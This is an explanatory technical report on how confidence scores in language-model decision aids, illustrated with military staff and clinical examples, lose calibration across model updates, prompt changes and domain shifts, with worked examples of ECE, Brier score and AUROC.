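# How confidence scores in language-model decision aids lose calibration across model updates and new domains

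## What does it mean for a confidence score to be calibrated?

A decision aid is software that advises a person, who then decides. Many recent ones run on a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from a set of probabilities. A military logistics officer might ask such an aid whether a bridge on a planned route will bear a loaded tank transporter. A doctor might ask whether two drugs are safe together. Some aids show a confidence score beside the answer, usually a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage, which the reader takes as the probability that the answer is correct.

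People use confidence scores to decide which answers to check. A staff section with two hundred answers and one hour cannot check them all, so it checks those with low scores and acts on the rest. The acceptance threshold is the score above which people act on an answer without further checking. Whether the staff set this threshold formally or by habit, it depends on an assumption about how often answers with a given score are right. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, a threshold of 0.9 lets through a known and perhaps tolerable share of errors. If they are right only seven times in ten, the error rate at that score is three times what the staff expect.

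Confidence scores are calibrated when they match the observed accuracy of the predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the standard reference on the subject, gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the scores are calibrated, about 80 of those predictions should be correct.

### The definition

Write $S$ for the score that the aid attaches to an answer, and $C$ for the answer's correctness, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, state perfect calibration as

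$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t \in [0, 1].$$

Take all the answers with a score of $t$, whatever $t$ is, and the fraction of them that are right equals $t$.

The equation looks like a property of the aid alone, and it is easy to read it that way. But a probability needs something to range over, and Guo and colleagues are explicit that this one ranges over the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels: which cases come up, how often, and what the right answer to each one is. It also needs a fixed system to produce the scores. A fuller notation would be

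$$\Pr_{v,\,D}(C = 1 \mid S = t) = t,$$

where $v$ is the model version, meaning one fixed state of a model and its settings, and $D$ is the population of cases. "Our scores are calibrated", with neither $v$ nor $D$ filled in, is not yet a claim that anyone can test.

Because calibration depends on $D$, a score can be calibrated overall but too high for some kinds of question, even when nothing changes. Suppose half of the answers scored 0.8 concern road movement, where the aid is right 95% of the time, and half concern river crossings, where it is right 65% of the time. The average is 80%, so the score is calibrated over the mixture. But if an officer asks only about river crossings, the answers scored 0.8 will be wrong 35% of the time.

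Calibration is also separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers, the older 5-layer LeNet and a 110-layer ResNet, on the same 100-category test. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. These image classifiers are a decade old, so the size of the gap shouldn't be assumed to hold for language models, but higher accuracy doesn't guarantee calibrated scores in either case.

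$C$ also requires that someone be able to mark the answer right or wrong. That is possible when the question is whether the bridge will bear the transporter, but a draft course of action has no answer key. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat confidence and correctness for such open-ended text as an unsolved problem. Hu and colleagues suggest splitting a long response into separate factual claims and scoring each one, but warn that checking the claims introduces its own errors. Much of what a military staff writes is open-ended, so a calibration figure for a staff tool will normally describe only the output that someone can check against a fact.

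### Where the score comes from

A language model does not come with a confidence score in the sense just defined, so someone has to construct one. There are several ways to do this.

One way is to read the probabilities that the model used in producing its answer. Vendors that expose them do so as logarithms, hence the name log-probabilities. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the probability of the whole answer is

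$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}),$$

the product of the probability of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. A long answer gets a tiny product whatever its merits, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which is the geometric mean. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.36 by the product and 0.71 by the root. Neither number is the probability that the answer is correct. Both measure how likely the model was to write those particular words. A model may be very likely to write a common misconception, and it may split its probability between two phrasings of the same truth.

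Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to state one in its own text, which is called verbalised confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a typical prompt, which requests "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The model generates this number token by token, like the rest of its reply. The two approaches can be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that stops the model just after it has written "0." in its confidence statement and reads the probability of each digit that could come next. Each digit is assigned the middle of its interval (an 8 counts as 0.85), and the score is the average of these ten values, weighted by the digits' probabilities. If the model puts 70% on 8 and 30% on 9, the score is 0.88, whereas the model would most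 likely have written 0.8.

The remaining common signal is agreement across repeated samples. The user puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the same answer comes back. Seven matching answers in ten give a score of 0.7. The method needs a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same, and its resolution depends on the number of samples. With four samples, the only possible scores for the most common answer are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* uses a variant that takes the most common answer and averages the verbalised scores of the samples that gave it. It uses four samples by default and 32 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

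Researchers disagree about which signal is best. As Kim and Kang recount, Tian and colleagues (2023) found verbalised confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement better than verbalised confidence. Kim and Kang's own experiment suggests that these findings differ partly because token probability depends on the prompt. Using five open models and four question-answering datasets, they fixed each model's answer, its verbalised score and whether it was marked correct, then measured the token probability of that same answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed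 which signal was better calibrated.

The five models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, though the effect also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion. I don't expect the same numbers from a commercial model, but the mechanism is general because the prompt $x$ appears in every factor of the product above. The "settings" in the definition of a model version therefore have to include the wording of the prompt. An integrator who rewrites the prompt changes $v$, even if the vendor changes nothing.

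### Which signals a user can obtain

Most buyers of a decision aid will be using a closed model, which the vendor runs on its own servers and customers can access only through an interface. They can get verbalised confidence from any model that answers in text, and they can measure agreement by making extra calls. They can get log-probabilities only if the vendor returns them, and for many recent models it does not.

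OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes an option that returns the log-probability of each output token, plus up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. According to the page, support for options differs by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users in an OpenAI developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, but also report getting some from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, in at least some cases with reasoning turned off. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lists log-probabilities as unsupported with reasoning models in its 2025 documentation.

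Google offered log-probabilities for its Gemini models and then withdrew them from a generation of models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests which had worked until that day now failed. The reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* said that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. Anyone who had built a confidence score on those numbers lost the score altogether, a failure that is easy to notice.

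Anthropic provides a compatibility layer so that programs written for OpenAI's interface can call its Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability options as "Ignored". According to the page, the layer drops most unsupported options without returning an error. It also returns only one answer per request, so a user who wants ten samples must make ten calls, whereas OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 answers in one call.

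For a staff tool on a closed model, the number on the screen will usually be a verbalised score, an agreement score, or something the integrator computed from them. Officers should know which it is, because a calibration result for one type of score does not apply to another.

### Measuring calibration

All the usual measures of calibration need a confidence score for each answer and a record of whether the answer was right. The organisation that deploys the aid will often have to collect this data itself, because vendors generally leave calibration out of their release reports.

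Scores vary almost continuously, and few answers share exactly the same one, so the first step is to sort the answers into bins, say ten of equal width. For each bin $B_m$, compute the accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, which is the fraction of its answers that are right, and the average score $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

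$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $M$ is the number of bins and $n$ the number of answers. An ECE of 0.09 means that scores miss the observed accuracy by nine percentage points on average. Like calibration itself, the figure belongs to a population. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, an agreement-based score had an ECE of 0.176 on familiar test material and 0.305 on unfamiliar material, before the authors applied the training method that they propose.

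A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with score on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, because fewer answers were right than the score implied, and a point above it indicates underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin. A point far from the diagonal may represent three answers or three thousand, so the diagram should have a histogram of the scores beside it.

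ECE depends on the choice of bins. It also runs too high in small samples, because chance makes each bin's accuracy differ slightly from its average score and taking absolute values stops these differences from cancelling. The choice of estimator sometimes has little effect. When Kim and Kang switched between ECE estimators, the gap they were measuring between verbalised and token scores moved by 0.005 to 0.027, whereas changing the prompt moved it by 0.287. A worse problem is that an aid can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for triage. If it is right 75% of the time and prints 0.75 beside every answer, its scores are calibrated but don't help staff choose which answers to check.

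The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the mean squared difference between the score $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. It penalises confidence scores that miss the observed frequencies and those that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, so you cannot tell from a change in the Brier score alone which of the two is responsible.

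AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) looks only at the separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-),$$

where $S^+$ is the score of the right answer and $S^-$ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the ranking carries no information. Adding 0.05 to every score would leave AUROC as it was, and for that reason Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful for deployment than a measure of calibration. That seems too harsh where people use scores to decide what to check. The ranking determines how many errors an hour of checking can catch. It can also move: in Kim and Kang's experiment, the change of prompt raised the average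 AUROC of the token scores from 0.568 to 0.757, so the order of the answers had changed along with the level of the scores.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a staff section asks a decision aid 100 questions. The vendor then replaces the model, and the section asks the new version the same questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the aid gives only scores of 0.9 or 0.6.

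| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a score of 0.9 | 50, of which 45 right | 90, of which 72 right |
| Answers with a score of 0.6 | 50, of which 30 right | 10, of which 6 right |
| Accuracy | 75% | 78% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.177 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Errors accepted at a threshold of 0.9 | 5 | 18 |

Version 1 is perfectly calibrated on these questions, since 45 of 50 is 90% and 30 of 50 is 60%. Version 2 is still calibrated at 0.6, but only 80% of its answers scored 0.9 are correct (72 of 90). This gap of 0.10 applies to nine tenths of the answers, so the ECE is 0.09. On a reliability diagram, the point for 0.9 is now below the diagonal, at a height of 0.8.

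Under the Brier score, the penalty for an answer given at 0.9 is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ if it is right and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ if it is wrong; at 0.6 the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. Over 100 answers, the penalties total 16.5 for Version 1 and 17.7 for Version 2. Of the increase of 0.012 per answer, 0.009 comes from the lost calibration ($0.9 \times 0.10^2$). The other 0.003 comes from the smaller difference in accuracy between the two groups of answers, which outweighs the small gain in overall accuracy.

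AUROC is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Version 1 has $75 \times 25 = 1{,}875$ such pairs. The right answer scores higher in 900 of them and 825 are ties, so its AUROC is $(900 + 412.5)/1{,}875 = 0.70$. Version 2 gives nearly every answer a score of 0.9, whether right or wrong, so 1,320 of its 1,716 pairs are ties. The right answer scores higher in only 288, which gives an AUROC of 0.55.

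Suppose the staff accept every answer with a score of 0.9, and check and correct all the others. With Version 1, they check 50 answers, and 5 errors get through. With Version 2, they check only 10, and 18 errors get through. Although the aid has become more accurate and the staff have followed the same rule, the section's finished work has fallen from 95% correct to 82% correct.

Hu and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to whoever deploys the model, who should weigh the costs of errors, of abstaining and of human review. In the simplest case, an accepted error costs $L$, a check costs $c$, and a check always finds the error. Accepting an answer with a true chance $t$ of being right is worthwhile when $(1 - t)L < c$, or $t > 1 - c/L$. If an error costs eight times as much as a check, the threshold is 0.875. Under Version 1, answers marked 0.9 had a true chance of 0.9, which is above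 the threshold, so the staff's habit was sound. Under Version 2, answers marked 0.9 have a true chance of 0.8, which is below it, so the staff should check everything.

If a check counts as a loss of 1 and an accepted error as a loss of 8, the old habit gives a total loss of 90 with Version 1 and 154 with Version 2. Checking every answer reduces the Version 2 total to 100. Even staff who knew exactly what had happened to the scores would be worse off than before the update, despite the more accurate model, because they could no longer use the scores to find a group of answers safe enough to accept. A different weighting of checks and errors would change these totals, and high enough accuracy could make up for the poorer ranking, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether an update leaves staff better off.

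In this example the questions stayed the same, so the whole change comes from the model. The other way for a score to lose calibration is for the cases to change, which could produce the same numbers without an update. Suppose the vendor leaves Version 1 alone, but the section moves to a region whose roads, units and place names are scarce in the model's training text. The aid might still print 0.9 beside most of its answers while only 80% of those answers are right. In the notation of the definition, $D$ has changed and $v$ has not.

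## Why do confidence scores become less reliable in an unfamiliar domain?

The staff section that moved to a new region and kept its old model experienced a domain shift. This is a difference between the material used to test or calibrate a system and the material it receives in use. Let $X$ be what the aid receives (the question and any attached reports) and $Y$ the true answer. A domain is a joint distribution $p(x, y)$, which can be factored as either $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Each kind of shift changes some of these factors but not others.

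A new domain can bring new kinds of input, which changes the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, but not the probability of each answer given the input, $p(y \mid x)$. For example, an integrator might test an aid on engineers' typed English reports about a bridge, but in the new domain the aid receives photographed police reports in Arabic. A competent reader could still learn as much about the bridge from a report, but the aid may extract less from it.

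A new domain may have a different **base rate**, which is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs. In that case $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. Suppose an aid labels reports of vehicle movement as attack preparation or routine traffic. Half of the reports may concern real preparations in a tense border sector, compared with one in ten in a quiet sector, even though preparations look the same in both.

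The relation between evidence and outcome, $p(y \mid x)$, can change even if the reports look the same as before. For example, fuel trucks moving forward at night used to precede an attack. Then the enemy learned that the staff watched for fuel trucks and began sending empty ones as decoys.

A move to a new domain usually involves all three causes. It is still useful to separate them, because a change in the base rate alone can make a score unreliable, even if the model is as skilled as before.

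### A new base rate

Suppose that, in both sectors, the aid that labels vehicle reports correctly identifies 60% of real preparations and mislabels 15% of routine movements as preparations. These numbers are invented.

| | Border sector | Quiet sector |
|---|---|---|
| Real preparations in 1,000 reports | 500 | 100 |
| Answers of "preparation" | 375, of which 300 right (80%) | 195, of which 60 right (31%) |
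| Answers of "routine" | 625, of which 425 right (68%) | 805, of which 765 right (95%) |
| Overall accuracy | 72.5% | 82.5% |

The integrator calibrates the aid in the border sector, so it prints 0.80 beside "preparation" and 0.68 beside "routine". In the quiet sector, the aid handles each type of report exactly as well as before and prints the same two scores, but its ECE is 0.31. Although overall accuracy is ten points higher than in the border sector, "preparation" answers marked 0.80 are wrong more than two times in three, and "routine" answers are right far more often than their score implies. The AUROC falls from 0.57 to 0.15, so staff who check the answers with the lowest scores would be checking answers that are more likely to be right.

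There is a general rule behind these figures. If $p$ is the old probability that a report with given features concerns a real preparation, $\pi$ the old base rate and $\pi'$ the new one, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

A probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. Lowering the base rate from one half to one tenth multiplies the odds by 1/9, which gives 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. Since the rule multiplies all odds by the same factor, an officer who sorts reports by probability of attack will still find the most likely ones at the top. But if the officer acts on every alarm marked 0.80, about 69% of those alarms will be false, rather than the expected 20%.

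Hospitals have the longest record of this effect because they have used statistical risk scores for decades and usually learn what happened to the patient. These scores depend on the base rate in the same way as confidence scores, although they give the chance of an event rather than the chance that an answer is right, and most come from models much simpler than language models.

The best-known study, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis et al., 2017), used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. The team tested each model on admissions from each of the next nine years. All seven still separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as before, but they came to overpredict risk. The overprediction grew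 over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives figures that explain the pattern. The c-statistic, which is the AUROC for predicting an event, stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The paper reports a larger gap for EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, against an actual 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Its c-statistic showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients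 would not have noticed the problem.

By a rough estimate, a lower base rate accounts for most of such a drift in one deployed system. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that estimates the chance that a US veteran will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the average predicted risk stayed at 3.7%, but the share of veterans who had the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among those above the 90th percentile of risk, the share fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. In the 2016 data, 48.4% of the veterans who went on to have the outcome were above that threshold, as were 8.5% of the rest. If those two rates had stayed the same, the 2020 base rate alone would have lowered the share above the threshold to 14.9%, which is more than four fifths of the decline. Kolla and colleagues found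 no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and most of the change came with the pandemic.

### A new relation between evidence and outcome

The base rate explains only part of what happened in the kidney study. In the thesis behind the study, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) links the growing overprediction to falling event rates, and the divergence between model types to changes in how the predictors related to the outcome. Models fitted to the same patients had learned different versions of that relation, and the changes affected their predictions differently.

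An enemy, unlike a patient, may well change its behavior to mislead the aid. If the enemy adds 225 decoy movements in the border sector that look exactly like the preparations the aid labels correctly, the number of alarms rises from 375 to 600. Only 300 are still right, so an alarm marked 0.80 is now right half the time. The staff cannot detect this change from the reports and can discover it only by learning how the cases turned out.

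Acting on a score can also change the relation between scores and outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors treat the patients whom a model marks as high-risk, some of the predicted events will not happen, and the model will appear to overestimate risk. Similarly, a commander who reinforces a crossing after an alarm may deter the attack. The alarm would then be recorded as false, although it was arguably correct, and staff who recalibrated the scores on such records would learn to ignore similar warnings.

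### New kinds of input

A calibrated confidence score matches actual accuracy only on average across a mix of cases, such as the road movements and river crossings that shared a score of 0.8. A new domain changes that mix, so the same score can correspond to a different accuracy. The new domain may also contain cases unlike any in the calibration set. Calibration placed no constraint on the scores for those cases because they weren't part of the original average.

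Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on data that differed increasingly from the training data. For the images, they used 16 types of distortion at five intensities each. Accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores fell as the distortion grew, for every method they compared. One method was temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant fitted on familiar examples. Its scores were well calibrated on undistorted images, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose steeply with distortion. On the advertising data, after the team scrambled some of the input categories, the temperature-scaled scores had a worse Brier score than the uncorrected ones.

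In the text experiment, which is closer to a staff tool, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small network to sort messages from ten internet newsgroups, then gave it messages from ten others, for which it had no correct label. Temperature scaling did little to raise its uncertainty on them. An aid with a fixed list of vehicle types would also have no correct label for a new type. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best in most of the experiments, and five networks gave most of the benefit, but even these scores became less reliable when the data differed from the training data.

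Those networks were tiny by current standards, but a fitted correction can fail in language models in the same way. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, worked with nine open reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. They drew two answers to each question, recorded whether they agreed, and fitted a calibration map from the model's token probability to the rate of agreement, which requires no answer key. A map fitted on the same maths dataset as the test questions reduced the average ECE on maths from 0.102 to 0.045. A map fitted on a different maths dataset gave an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the raw token probabilities. Both datasets consist of maths problems, so a user might not have thought of them as different domains.

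Other shifts did less damage. The fitted map still had a lower error than the raw probabilities across groups of languages, such as Romance and non-Romance (0.081 against 0.135), and across question-answering datasets (0.180 against 0.290). But its error across datasets was almost double the 0.094 it had on familiar questions. Zollo and colleagues had more success when they trained a new score on the model's internal activity and then calibrated it, which gave an ECE of 0.095 under the maths shift. An old map can therefore be better or worse than none, and the user cannot tell which without some answers from the new domain.

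A language may affect calibration more when the model barely knows it. For one model, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.24 in German, 0.41 in Arabic and 0.50 in Bengali, where almost none of the answers were right. The exact figures need some caution because the Brier scores printed for Arabic and Bengali are lower than the square of the ECE, which is impossible when a Brier score is computed in the usual way.

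A developer can train a model to state better confidence scores instead of correcting them afterwards. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models this way, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. The models stated one confidence score before reasoning and another after answering, and the training rewarded correct answers and scores that matched the results. All the training questions were maths problems with numerical answers. The researchers then tested the second score on unseen maths problems and on three unfamiliar sets: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions, of which these models get only about 5% right).

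| ECE | 7B before | 7B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (training domain) | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 |

The training helped on every subject tested, including those it didn't cover, which a fitted temperature usually can't do. But scores are off by 30 to 40 points on SimpleQA, compared with two or three on maths, so a buyer who saw only the maths results would expect much smaller errors. The 30B model's result on GPQA is an encouraging exception, though that set has only 198 questions. The maths figures are slightly too favourable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same questions to choose which stage of training to report.

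### Why the error is usually overconfidence

A score becomes overconfident when accuracy falls and the score does not fall with it. The simplest case is a score that hardly varies. Finlay and colleagues compared their method with others, including one in which the model states its confidence only before it reasons. In the 30B model, this gave an ECE of 0.023 on maths, almost as good as their own method, but an AUROC of 0.508, so the score was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

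Outside maths, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.190 on GPQA (61.4% accuracy), 0.183 on TriviaQA (62.1%) and 0.756 on SimpleQA (4.9%). Assigning a confidence of 0.805 to every answer would give the same ECE, to within about 0.001, on all three datasets and on maths. The model had apparently learned roughly how often it was right on maths problems and kept reporting that number on other datasets, even where its accuracy was much lower.

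Most scores vary more than this, but a weaker form of the same problem is common. Zollo and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy for 36 combinations of model and dataset, and found that the calibration error of both token probabilities and verbalised confidence grew substantially as accuracy fell. A model that is nearly always confident will look calibrated on questions it nearly always gets right. Its good calibration in the home domain was partly luck, and it becomes less calibrated when the questions get harder.

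The scores are stuck near the top of the scale partly because of how models are trained. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked calibration during the training of image classifiers and the fine-tuning of a language model. Expected calibration error (ECE) reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. In an image classifier, confidence on examples that had scored low early in training gradually rose almost to the level of the easy ones. A later stage of training, in which developers adjust a language model to produce replies that people prefer, adds to the problem. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes overconfidence as the main calibration failure of models after this stage, and notes that a temperature fitted in one domain often does not carry over to another.

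Asking a model to judge its own answers doesn't remove its overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in an answer presented as their own with their confidence in the same answer presented as the user's. Models were generally more confident when the answer was presented as their own, whether or not it was correct. For one group of wrong answers, confidence rose from close to zero when they were presented as the user's to as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's.

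If the new domain is easier than the old one, a score that changes too little will be too low rather than too high, as it was for the "routine" answers in the quiet sector. The prompt can also change the direction of the error. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident about events they rated likely, but when the prompt asked for the forecast as a narrative, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. An officer who has heard that "these models are overconfident" and subtracts ten points from every score is therefore applying a correction that nobody has tested in that domain.

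### Wrong scores that still rank, and scores that no longer rank

In most of the clinical cases above, the scores were wrong but their order was still useful. The same can happen with language models. Before the calibration training, the 7B model in the study by Finlay and colleagues had a poor ECE of 0.276 on TriviaQA but a respectable AUROC of 0.763. Staff using such an aid could not trust the scores themselves, but they could still check the lowest-scored answers first.

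In a biomedical study, the order also disappeared. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method meant to save effort by having a model look up medical texts only when its confidence was low. The study used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and 500 questions from each of three sets. The confidence score was the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers.

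| Question set | Accuracy without texts | AUROC of the score | Change in accuracy if it always uses texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 72.2% | 0.781 | +2.4 points |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 0.891 | −1.4 points |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 0.506 | +11.2 points |

The score could pick out likely errors on the exam questions, where the texts made little difference. On the specialist questions, where the texts nearly doubled the model's accuracy, the score was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper describes the high AUROCs as "well calibrated", but in this report's terms AUROC measures ranking, and the paper did not report calibration error.

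They then tried other signals on 200 of the specialist questions. Verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.391, and agreement across five samples had 0.522, partly because the model often gave the same wrong answer every time. These figures show at most that the signals didn't rank answers usefully. She and colleagues go further and read the figures below 0.5 as a sign that high confidence on these questions indicates a wrong answer. But only about 30 of the 200 answers were right, so an AUROC of 0.39 is hard to distinguish from 0.5, and their tables are inconsistent about the main score, listing its AUROC as 0.506, 0.45 and 0.391.

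Recalibration cannot repair this. A calibration map that only raises or lowers scores, without changing their order, leaves the AUROC where it was. And if right and wrong answers receive the same spread of scores, so that $\Pr(S = t \mid C = 1) = \Pr(S = t \mid C = 0)$ for every $t$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = t) = \Pr(C = 1) = 0.148.$$

The only calibrated score is then 0.148 for every answer. The researchers tried five corrections, including one that borrows from conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach error guarantees to predictions. The best reached an AUROC of 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. For an untested domain, they advise looking up the texts every time. The equivalent for a staff section is to check every answer.

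Better models have not clearly solved the problem. She and colleagues repeated the test with verbalised confidence in five much larger models, using 200 questions from each set. The AUROC fell from 0.869 on the licensing exam to 0.614 on the specialist questions for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 0.842 to 0.538 for GLM-5.1, and from 0.815 to 0.532 for MiniMax-M2.5. The other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, were already near 0.5 on the exam, meaning their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The exam figures are uncertain because a model that gets 95% of 200 questions right has only ten wrong answers to compare with its right ones. Very low accuracy can't fully explain the drop, since Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% of the specialist questions correctly.

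The specialist questions are also harder than the licensing exam's and have ten options instead of four, so the study can't separate the effect of a change in subject from that of a change in difficulty. This makes the warning broader for a staff, since questions can become harder even within the subject on which the aid was calibrated.

ECE alone does not reveal this kind of failure. After calibration training, the 7B model of Finlay and colleagues had nearly the same ECE on TriviaQA (0.082) as on GPQA (0.093), but its AUROC was 0.809 on TriviaQA and only 0.585 on GPQA.

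### What exists for military and intelligence questions

Recent defence benchmarks provide very little evidence about whether confidence scores are reliable, because they concentrate on whether the answers are correct. *MA-Bench* (2026) grades operational planning against doctrine, and *SALUTE* (2026) scores multiple-choice and open answers on doctrine and defence news. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) reports accuracy above 93% in most categories of military rules for its best models, which are now old. A staff can use such a figure to estimate roughly how many errors to expect on similar questions, but not to judge whether a confidence score of 0.9 on one of those answers can be trusted.

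The closest test of calibration on intelligence work is *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), which had language models classify reports of conflict events in Nigeria and Cameroon. Their raw Brier scores ranged from 0.128 to 0.374, and they were often overconfident when wrong. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so the models with the highest Brier scores gave confidence scores that were worse than none.

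The study also tested two corrections. Temperature scaling improved the Brier score by less than 0.001 on average. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from old scores to new ones, reduced it by 17.2% in Nigeria and 27.7% in Cameroon. A wrong base rate is a plausible explanation, though other errors could produce the same pattern. For a yes-or-no question, adjusting for a new base rate adds a constant to the log-odds, which can move a score across 0.5. Temperature scaling can't do this because it only multiplies the log-odds by a constant. The results suggest that the choice of correction matters on this kind of material.

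In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), two models failed in different ways at predicting conflict escalation. A model with 70 billion parameters predicted escalation in every case from the most neglected conflict zones. GPT-4o never predicted it in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed all five escalations that occurred. A simple statistical baseline, which used eleven numbers about recent events and no information about which country a case came from, caught all five but also raised about 17 false alarms. The study measured classification, not calibration, but when a model gives the same answer for every case in a region, only its confidence score could distinguish between them.

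Calibration figures are easier to find for general forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five models on questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. Their average confidence was 74% to 82%, and their accuracy was 65% to 69%. These models are a year old, and market questions have clear wording and a definite closing date, which intelligence requirements often lack. I expect the gap between confidence and accuracy to differ on a staff's own questions, but I don't know whether it would be larger or smaller.

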